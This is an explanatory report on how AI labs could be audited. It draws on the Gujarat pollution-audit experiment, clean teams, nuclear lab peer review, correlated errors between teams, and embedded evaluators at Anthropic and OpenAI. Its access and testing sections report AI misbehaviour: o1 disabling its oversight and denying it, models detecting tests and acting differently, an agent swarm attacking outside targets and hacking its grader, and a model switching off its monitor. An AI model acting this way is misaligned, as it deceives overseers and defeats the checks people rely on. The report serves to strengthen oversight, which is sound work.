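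Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, in 2009 and 2010. The other half kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
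- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were.

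The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Readings just below the limit were still more common in the audits than in the repeat measurements, so some misreporting continued.

Average pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to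 clean up. The regulator seldom took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors can take the higher pay and keep inventing numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still gain from a reputation for leniency, which works against the rechecks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit.

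### A pool for AI auditors

A similar scheme for AI would collect money from all the labs and have an administrator assign auditors whom the labs could not dismiss. The obvious objection is that there are too few labs and auditors for a lottery to work. The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms and several hundred plants, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members. Most evaluators specialise, and if only two groups could assess biological risks, the choice between them would still be fairly predictable. Every auditor would also expect to deal with every lab again.

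But even a small lottery takes the decision away from the lab. The administrator could hold a separate draw for each speciality and assign auditors for several years, giving them time to learn how the lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits of this kind. Random assignment would do less to limit the influence of friendships and shared beliefs, because most people in the pool would come from the same circle. The administrator would have to recruit from outside that circle to change this.

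Rechecking is harder to carry over to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant in the same way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that labs don't yet make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR, so this is an evaluator's view of the field. A second team could still rerun a sample of tests or compare an auditor's account with the lab's logs, but it could not recheck a judgement about risk in the same way, and nobody could fairly calculate a bonus for accuracy.

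The improvement in the plants' behaviour is the result least certain to carry over to AI labs, because it depended on a regulator that could shut off a plant's electricity. A lab that volunteers for an audit may lose nothing by ignoring the result. The experiment therefore gives good reason to stop labs from choosing their own auditors, but much less reason to expect honest reports alone to make labs safer.

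### Licensed firms that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight. Fathom, an American non-profit, has turned a related proposal into model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and several American bills would license them. Fathom's own version makes certification voluntary and uses incentives to attract companies. Fathom's op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares the process to a product crash test and distinguishes it from an audit of whether a lab kept its word. An IVO that tests products in this way could miss the company-wide problems that other auditors look for.

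Supporters argue that private firms understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their tests faster than legislators can change a law. But *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an article by the Institute for Law and AI in AI Frontiers, argues that developers would typically choose and pay their IVO under current plans, so IVOs could compete to be the easiest to satisfy.

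Supporters reply that the government can take away a lenient firm's licence. IVOs might also have to report to someone other than their client. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a draft federal bill under which an IVO would notify the US attorney general, and those of participating states, if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. These safeguards help only if the IVO reports what it finds. Gujarat's auditors also held official certificates, which needed renewal by the regulator every two years and could be withdrawn for false reports. No audit team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet many auditors still invented their readings. A licensing scheme would probably need independent rechecks from the start, and someone other than the lab should preferably choose the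 firm.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI would make developers buy liability insurance instead. The lab would still choose and pay the company that inspects it, but an insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage. LawAI explains that safer customers cost insurers less in claims, so insurers that reduce risk can lower premiums and win more business. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from any further reduction in risk, so it has reason to monitor the customer and encourage precautions. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive.

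However, insurers can only price risks they can see. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't tell which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. Those insurers also can't tell whether their riskiest customers are the keenest to buy cover, or whether customers become careless once they have it. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't verify what customers told them about their security.

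Much of that criticism concerns ordinary businesses that use AI. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so an insurer could refuse to cover one until its inspectors had seen the lab's records. A lab would find that refusal hard to ignore if the law required it to have insurance.

The size of the possible losses is a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to lose and a lab's model could cause $1 trillion of damage. The insurer has no reason to distinguish between a $10 billion accident and one a hundred times worse, since either would bankrupt it. It also has little reason to worry about harm that the courts wouldn't hold the lab liable for. Insurance therefore suits common, moderate accidents better than the catastrophes that worry most AI safety researchers, unless the state covers the largest losses and sets conditions in return.

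### Public inspectors

Gyges prefers government regulation, which a lab can't opt out of. The government can also give its inspectors powers that no private evaluator has.

Governments have trouble hiring enough experts, though, and their inspectors may come under political pressure, as the recent troubles at the American testing centre suggest. Public inspection can also be unreliable. Gujarat introduced private auditors because its court thought the state's own inspections had failed. Public inspectors also have little political support in Washington at present. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself.

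A public body could also leave some of the work to private evaluators, if it chose them, paid them and had a second team recheck a sample of their findings, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Some public money already goes to independent evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also has a contract to advise the European AI Office.

### The shortage of auditors

All five arrangements draw on the same few people. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team inside Anthropic has six members. Placing a team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require 36 people, slightly more than METR's whole staff, including its administrative and policy staff.

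Six may also be too few for one lab. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. For example, if nobody on the audit team understands how the lab builds its training data, the team can't audit that work. The $1 billion each from Anthropic and Accenture could train many more evaluators, but those evaluators would begin their careers working for a lab's contractor.

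Until the field grows, a rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at a lab would leave few qualified auditors. It would be more practical to be strict about conflicts that a contract can remove, such as shares, other business and fees that depend on the result, and to manage personal ties by mixing the teams. Desai argues that audits need both AI specialists and people with experience checking companies' internal controls.

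## Keeping people who see secrets apart from people who compete

With so few qualified auditors, some of the people who see one lab's secrets will later work for a competitor or audit one. They will still remember what they learned after the job ends and they have returned the documents and the laptop.

Suppose an engineer at one lab reviews a competitor and learns that it spent heavily on a promising training method that failed. Back at her own lab, a colleague proposes the same method. If she objects, she gives away the competitor's secret, and if she keeps quiet, her employer wastes money on the method too. She may also argue against the idea without remembering where her doubts came from. She is honest but still has a conflict of interest, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't remove it, because nobody can check which of her opinions rest on what she saw.

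Other industries handle this problem by controlling who works on what. Companies planning a merger use clean teams, software firms use clean-room development, and the American nuclear weapons programme has two design laboratories that check each other's work.

### Clean teams

Two companies that plan to merge need to study each other's costs and plans, but they remain competitors until the deal closes, and it may collapse. If their managers saw everything, they could use it to coordinate prices, which is why competition authorities take an interest. So the companies show the most sensitive material only to a clean team, which JD Supra's *Back to School* defines as people who may see it because they have no part in competitively sensitive work. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which enforces American competition law, suggests safeguards that amount to five steps:

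1. The company under review shares as little as the review requires.
2. Outside lawyers vet each member of the team, including anyone who joins late. Nobody responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning may join, and outside consultants can do some of the work.
3. Members read the documents in a data room that doesn't let them download or email anything. They may discuss the contents only with each other and with the outside consultants.
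4. If managers need a report, the team removes names and combines figures so that individual secrets don't show. A lawyer checks the report before it leaves the team.
5. When the review ends, members destroy the documents. The contract can also require them to destroy their own analyses.

The FTC's guidance doesn't say how long clean team members must stay away from competing work afterwards, so the companies have to settle that by contract. VectorShift's *Clean team*, a software vendor's glossary entry and so a weak source, says that employees often agree to stay out of pricing and sales "for a period", but doesn't say how long. The length matters less in a merger, because the two competitors become one company if the deal succeeds. AI labs would still be competitors after reviewing each other, as companies are after a failed merger.

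AI labs would also find it harder to choose the members. In most mergers, the people to keep out are those who set prices, and an accountant can do the review without them. In an AI lab, the researchers who design the training should be kept out, but they are also the people who know what to look for in a competitor's model. The lab would have to take good researchers off their normal work to do the review.

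Suppose six researchers review a competitor for four months and then stay off model development for a year. Their lab loses 96 person-months of development work for 24 person-months of review. The researchers could still usefully spend the year on security or on evaluating their own lab's finished models. A year is only a guess at how long a training secret stays valuable, though it matches the one-year lag in Brundage and colleagues' definition of the frontier. The team would need little computing power, since it would test existing models rather than train new ones.

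A researcher can also resign and join a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which generally refuses to enforce agreements that prevent this, so a lab can control what team members work on only while it employs them. The team's report may leak secrets too. The FTC warns that readers can sometimes piece together confidential facts from several harmless documents, and it wants more careful redaction in markets with only a few well-known companies. When there are only a handful of frontier labs, replacing a lab's name with "one developer" does little to hide its identity.

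A clean team's failure would be hard to notice, because computer logs can record file copying but not a hint dropped over lunch. A lab could keep a record of what former clean team members work on, and an outsider could check whether their colleagues had suddenly abandoned a line of experiments that the competitor had found useless. Such a change would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove a leak, because labs often reach the same conclusions separately.

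No frontier lab has publicly said that it uses a clean team to review a competitor, and there seems to be no detailed public proposal for one.

### Clean-room development

In clean-room development, one group studies an existing product and writes a specification of what it does. Another group, which has never seen the product's code, builds a new version from the specification. Copyright protects the code but not the function it performs, so the builders can legally imitate the function as long as none of the code reaches them. The company keeps records of everything that passes between the groups in case it has to prove in court that the builders never received any of the code.

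Phoenix Technologies used the method in 1984 to imitate IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a personal computer and connects its hardware to other software. IBM had published the code in a manual, but nobody else could legally copy it. At Phoenix, engineers who had read the code described what it did, and a programmer who had not read it wrote a new BIOS from their description. Phoenix then sold the new BIOS to other manufacturers, who could use it to build computers that ran the same software as IBM's.

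Engineers working separately can produce similar results, as a lawsuit between the chipmakers NEC and Intel showed. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had an engineer who had never seen Intel's microcode write a new version from a specification, and parts of that version resembled Intel's too. In 1989 the judge accepted this as strong evidence that the similarities came from the constraints of the task rather than copying.

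This approach doesn't carry over easily to AI, because the secret in a training method is the idea itself. A specification telling the builders which data to use, and in what order, would reveal the secret no matter who wrote the code.

Clean-room development could still help labs share tests. Suppose an auditor at one lab finds that the lab's model behaves better whenever file names suggest it is being tested. The auditor could write a specification for a test that varies the file names and compares the model's behaviour, without mentioning how the lab trained the model. Engineers at a competing lab could then build their own version without seeing the first lab's files or showing the auditor their model.

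This arrangement would need two small groups and someone to read the specification before it passes between them, but no more computing power than any other test. The difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. Too little may lead the engineers to build a test that misses the problem, and too much may reveal the training method. The engineers will also have questions, and the auditor could easily reveal too much in a casual answer, so the two should communicate only in writing. The arrangement fails if anyone moves from one group to the other. To detect leaks, the audited lab could plant a few harmless but distinctive details in the files the auditor reads. If one of them turned up in the competitor's work, the lab would know that information had leaked.

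Nobody appears to have publicly proposed clean-room development for AI audits, and no lab has announced that it uses it for this purpose.

### The two weapons laboratories

The American government founded a second nuclear design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 to compete with the original one at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered, Livermore's task was to pursue deliberately different designs, which would also reduce the risk that all the designers shared the same blind spots. Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 it was succeeding. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the history of the two laboratories, describes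 an informal rule that neither laboratory should duplicate the other's work.

During the Cold War the laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions, but they still shared the results of failed tests to find the flaw. They reviewed each other's work less often than they do now, because a test explosion showed whether a design worked. In one well-known review, Los Alamos showed that Livermore's idea for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb was not feasible.

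After the United States stopped test explosions in 1992, the laboratories came to rely much more on checking each other's work. The National Academies describe a process that the laboratories' directors helped to start in 2008. The director responsible for a warhead specifies issues for a team at the other laboratory to examine. The team uses its own methods and computer models and reports directly to that director, who includes its findings and the response of the warhead's designers in a yearly assessment.

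A federal statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets out similar terms. It gives the outside team access to all data from past underground tests and weapons inspections, and requires it to do its own calculations and experiments. A "red team" that includes experts from other laboratories then challenges both the laboratory's assessment and the outside team's. Giving reviewers all the evidence while keeping their analyses separate is much easier when the government owns both laboratories and neither can lose customers to the other.

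The evidence that these reviews work is encouraging but limited. The National Academies judged them healthy on the whole and found no clear case of reviewers missing a problem, but also found few cases of a review leading to a major correction. They suggest that much of the benefit comes earlier, when designers preparing for a review recheck their calculations and notice their own mistakes. But without test explosions, a flaw that both laboratories missed could remain hidden for decades. The Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, paid for the study, and the National Academies' committee included a retired member of Los Alamos.

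In 1996 and 1997, two teams began separately re-examining every part of the W76 warhead. The job took years, and the laboratories then switched to smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. Some observers also worry that the laboratories are growing too alike as they share computer codes and staff move between them.

Too much separation can also do harm. In a later design study for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, experts from the competing laboratories could not criticise each other's designs before the government saw them. The National Academies concluded that this made the study less useful and left lasting mistrust. They recommend letting competitors review each other's work and answer criticism before anyone presents the results to outsiders.

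### Whether separate teams make different mistakes

People who argue for separate teams assume that one will catch what the other misses. Engineers once assumed the same about software, and proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the versions would fail independently.

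They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly.

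Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Several students had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, and all the shared faults the researchers had examined by then appeared at both universities.

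Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small problem, and that their result doesn't make separate versions useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs used the wrong kind of circle in the same two calculations.

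Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. One very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. It failed 10,469 times, but two better programs could usually outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group make together.

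A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes could matter in an audit. Suppose each of two teams misses a serious flaw with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their misses are correlated, there is a second term to add. For teams with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation of *ρ*, the formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, becomes:

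P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that the two teams miss flaws independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss the flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. Out of 100 such flaws, one team would miss 20, two independent teams would miss 4, and these two teams would miss 12. The second team is still useful, but it catches only half as many of the first team's misses as an independent team would.

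Lowering each audit team's miss rate can help more than choosing teams that think differently. Halving the correlation between their misses to 0.25 would reduce the problems both teams miss from 12 to 8 in 100, while halving each team's miss rate to 0.1 would reduce them to 5.5. Using different types of AI models also made little difference when Gorbett and colleagues paired models to judge whether claims were true. In one version of the experiment, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

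The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, because none of these experiments measured human auditors. The experiments do show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their mistakes independent.

### Parallel teams at an AI lab

Two teams could build the same AI system separately, but for a frontier model this would require a second group of researchers and roughly twice the computing power. Paying two teams to assess one model is much cheaper, since even a second AAL-2 audit would cost a lab little compared with training. But evaluators are scarce, and the lab would need twice as many.

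The lab would give both teams the same access and the same question, such as whether its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to sabotage code. The teams would choose their own methods and have no contact with each other. Each would send its findings to a third party, so that neither could revise them unnoticed after seeing the other's. The teams would read and criticise each other's work only after both had submitted their findings, and the final report would include any remaining disagreement.

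The teams could still make the same mistakes if they learned the job at the same organisation or used the same published tests. The lab could also mislead both. In the earlier example of agents running outside the monitor, two teams that relied on the lab's list of agents would both miss the research team that wasn't on it. It would be better for one team to start from the computing records and the other from staff interviews.

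AI agents are attractive for this kind of work because a lab can delete them after they have read secret files, but using them could make the teams more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially models that are accurate or come from the same developer. Two teams that use the same model to search a lab's logs may therefore overlook the same entries. If that model comes from the lab under audit, it may also share blind spots with the system it is checking.

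Comparing the two teams' findings won't necessarily reveal the problem. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching a sample twice and counting how many animals turn up both times, and auditors could estimate the number of flaws in the same way. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each team finds 80 of them. If the correlation between their findings is 0.5, both teams would find the same 72 flaws, and together they would find 88. The biologists' method would give an estimated total of 80 × 80 ÷ 72, or about 89, which suggests that only one flaw remains to be found when there are actually 12.

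A more reliable check is for the third party to plant flaws that only it knows about. If it planted 50 and each of two teams missed 10, the teams would miss about two of the same flaws if their misses were independent. If they missed six of the same flaws, the correlation between their misses would be about 0.5, although with so few flaws chance could account for part of the difference. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones.

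The closest proposal for AI is Brundage and colleagues' AAL-4, which includes several independent audit teams. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions call for several evaluators at each lab but don't require the lab to keep them apart. Anthropic has agreed to host both METR and Accenture, but no frontier lab, including Anthropic, is publicly known to have had two isolated teams answer the same question and then review each other's work.

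## Giving auditors access

Even two well-separated audit teams can find only what the lab lets them see. That access can range from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the lab's office. Anthropic aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, but most outsiders start out knowing much less.

### The ladder of access

In the earlier example, a model sometimes switches off the software monitoring it. An auditor with a customer's account can give the model long tasks, attach a monitor and count how often the monitor stops working. This can show that the version on sale has the problem, but not how the model would behave without the lab's filters.

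The next level of access is a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and SecureBio have both had this for some of their tests. If the public model refuses to write an attack on a company's network, the auditor can't tell whether it is able to write one. Testing the model without safeguards lets the auditor find out. This matters because a criminal could use that ability after getting round the filters, or after stealing the weights and training the refusals away.

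Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full text can indicate whether a model switched off its monitor by accident, while tidying up files, or to avoid detection. Apollo Research did not have this text when it tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In one test, o1 disabled its oversight and then denied having done so. Apollo could only ask the model to summarise its reasoning, and OpenAI stressed that such summaries may not accurately reflect that reasoning.

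An auditor with access to a model's reasoning and weights can also alter what happens inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's head (Hobbhahn, 2025), reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers can't run that experiment.

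Training records can show when the model began switching off its monitor and whether the lab was rewarding it for doing so. METR is about to examine such records at OpenAI, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will search OpenAI's largest reward-based training run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query copies of the model saved during the run and read the model's attempts at its tasks.

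Auditors can learn what a company knew from its documents. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025 using existing internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A year later Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a great deal of other unpublished data, which METR used in judging that the company's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, draws on the same data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with this material, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

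An auditor also needs someone to explain which documents matter. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with nothing, and that auditors need access to people above all. For example, an engineer might mention that her team turned the monitor off for a week because it slowed their experiments, a fact that nobody may have written down.

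An evaluator who works on site at a lab may hear informally about a change to a system, check the live system that afternoon and ask the engineer what else changed. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site makes it easier to follow up unexpected findings. They also expect a faster response to incidents, because the evaluators already know the systems and have agreed terms with the lab. An evaluator working from home with an employee's login could do some of the same work, but the lab would have less control over what happens to its secrets.

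Access can't make up for poor methods, though. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Why tests of the finished model fall short

The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing models internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. An audit timed for the model's release would have come after the break-in, and Apollo Research argues that no test of the finished model could have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

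Models may also detect that they are being tested. During tests, some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Hobbhahn put the rate of test awareness at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% for some experimental models trained with rewards. These figures are a year old, and the newer models that Apollo and others have tested mention testing more often.

Models also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be setting them. When that person seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average. The finding does not show that models hide misbehaviour from lab staff, since a more cautious answer may be a better one.

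A small average difference could still matter for rare failures. If a model did something dangerous in 1% of tasks for customers and 0.5% of tasks for lab staff, the difference would be only half a percentage point, but an auditor whom the model treated as staff would see the failure half as often as customers did.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, so an auditor who reads it may find no sign that the model has adjusted its behaviour. Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

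Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think they are looking. Moving the auditor into the lab could make this harder, because the model may mistake an evaluator on a company laptop for an employee. But an embedded evaluator could get such samples from logs of the model's ordinary work for other people. Steinhardt objects that random samples of this kind don't help anyone anticipate new problems. The auditor would still have to stage situations that haven't yet come up and compare the model's behaviour in them with the logs.

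### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

In his essay, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that labs must improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He also pointed to the Hugging Face incident, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

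His plan begins with each frontier lab giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The later agreements depend on the evaluators because a lab that has promised to slow down could be secretly training a stronger model, and its rivals have little reason to hold back unless someone can check that it isn't.

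Amodei wants the evaluators to verify that a lab follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for other labs, and called on governments to require the same of those labs. Anthropic would gain from such a rule because its competitors would bear the same burden, but this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

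Charnock and colleagues cite two precedents for giving auditors access. The American statute on national banks lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and a rule for nuclear power plants gives the regulator's resident inspectors access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Employee-level access is therefore an established idea in dangerous industries. But the law backs those inspectors, whereas METR couldn't compel anyone at Anthropic to answer a question.

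Charnock and colleagues try to secure by contract some of what the law provides in banking. Like the AI Evaluator Forum, they would tie evaluators' access to that of comparable employees. Evaluators would also get anything else they asked for, unless the lab gave them a specific reason for refusing. The assessment would run continuously. Until that is feasible, the paper recommends periodic visits of flexible length, with follow-ups after serious incidents.

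### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic was the first lab to bring evaluators in. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving METR access, and it gave METR's six-person team company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

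Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI announced its first four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo will test its four claims about models working covertly against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. METR will examine the large training run and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of this work.

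| Arrangement | People | Duration | Systems open to them | Staff they may question | Exclusions | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic, which hosts METR by choice |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected released and unreleased models, saved copies from training, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Approved staff; others after Apollo has involved OpenAI | Internal Slack | Ends on schedule; any extension needs OpenAI's consent |
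| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Models' inner workings | Unclear | Internal Slack | OpenAI, which hosts Goodfire by choice |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Saved copies, task attempts and monitoring records from the largest reward-based training run | Unclear | Internal Slack; other training runs, in the first phase | OpenAI, which hosts METR by choice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI approves each one | 6 weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with their full reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Unclear | Internal Slack; any further access OpenAI refuses | Ends on schedule; a fuller assessment is planned for early 2027 |

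The last column is based on there being no law that requires either company to host evaluators. Where the entry for Anthropic is unclear, METR may still face limits. The clearest difference is that Anthropic describes broad, continuing access for one team, while OpenAI has given each of its evaluators a defined job.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes OpenAI's pilots and thinks the company chose credible partners, but he argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which he reads as a retreat to a weaker commitment. He also says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

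Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out an evaluator's blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four groups can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another.

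OpenAI replies that it is giving evaluators deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, including those that matter most for checking current safety claims. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

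Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. An employee who assesses risks at OpenAI doesn't need the company's permission to start a conversation with a colleague. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has no obvious reason to play down its own project, says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It can request more access as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refuses.

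OpenAI's point about standards is only partly fair. The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard on operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its terms. Two months earlier, the Forum had also published its minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, which OpenAI could have adopted. Still, nobody has much experience running such assessments, and starting with narrow ones is a reasonable way to get it.

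The charge of retreat is harder to establish. Failing to mention a promise doesn't mean abandoning it, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access early in 2027. METR already has more access than it did during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, when it couldn't query the model involved. It can now query saved copies from OpenAI's largest training run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. If the 2027 follow-up is no broader than the pilot, Mowshowitz's reading will look much stronger.

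### Google, Meta and xAI

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, collaborated closely with METR on a 2026 study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety frameworks provide for external evaluations only "as appropriate".

Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have signalled general support for embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report this separately from the firm commitments by Amodei and Altman. General support doesn't settle how many people a company will admit or what they may see, and the dispute over OpenAI's pilots shows that these details matter.

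### Cultural capture

An evaluator who spends months inside a lab may come to see its problems as the staff see them, which is what Lilian Edwards meant by cultural capture. Chiodo describes how auditors could get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday nights, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

Chiodo also wants auditors to spend their time with people rather than documents, but the conversations in which staff explain a puzzling log entry build friendships too. Even an honest auditor who knows how hard the monitoring team works may accept its explanation for a missed warning without asking for the records.

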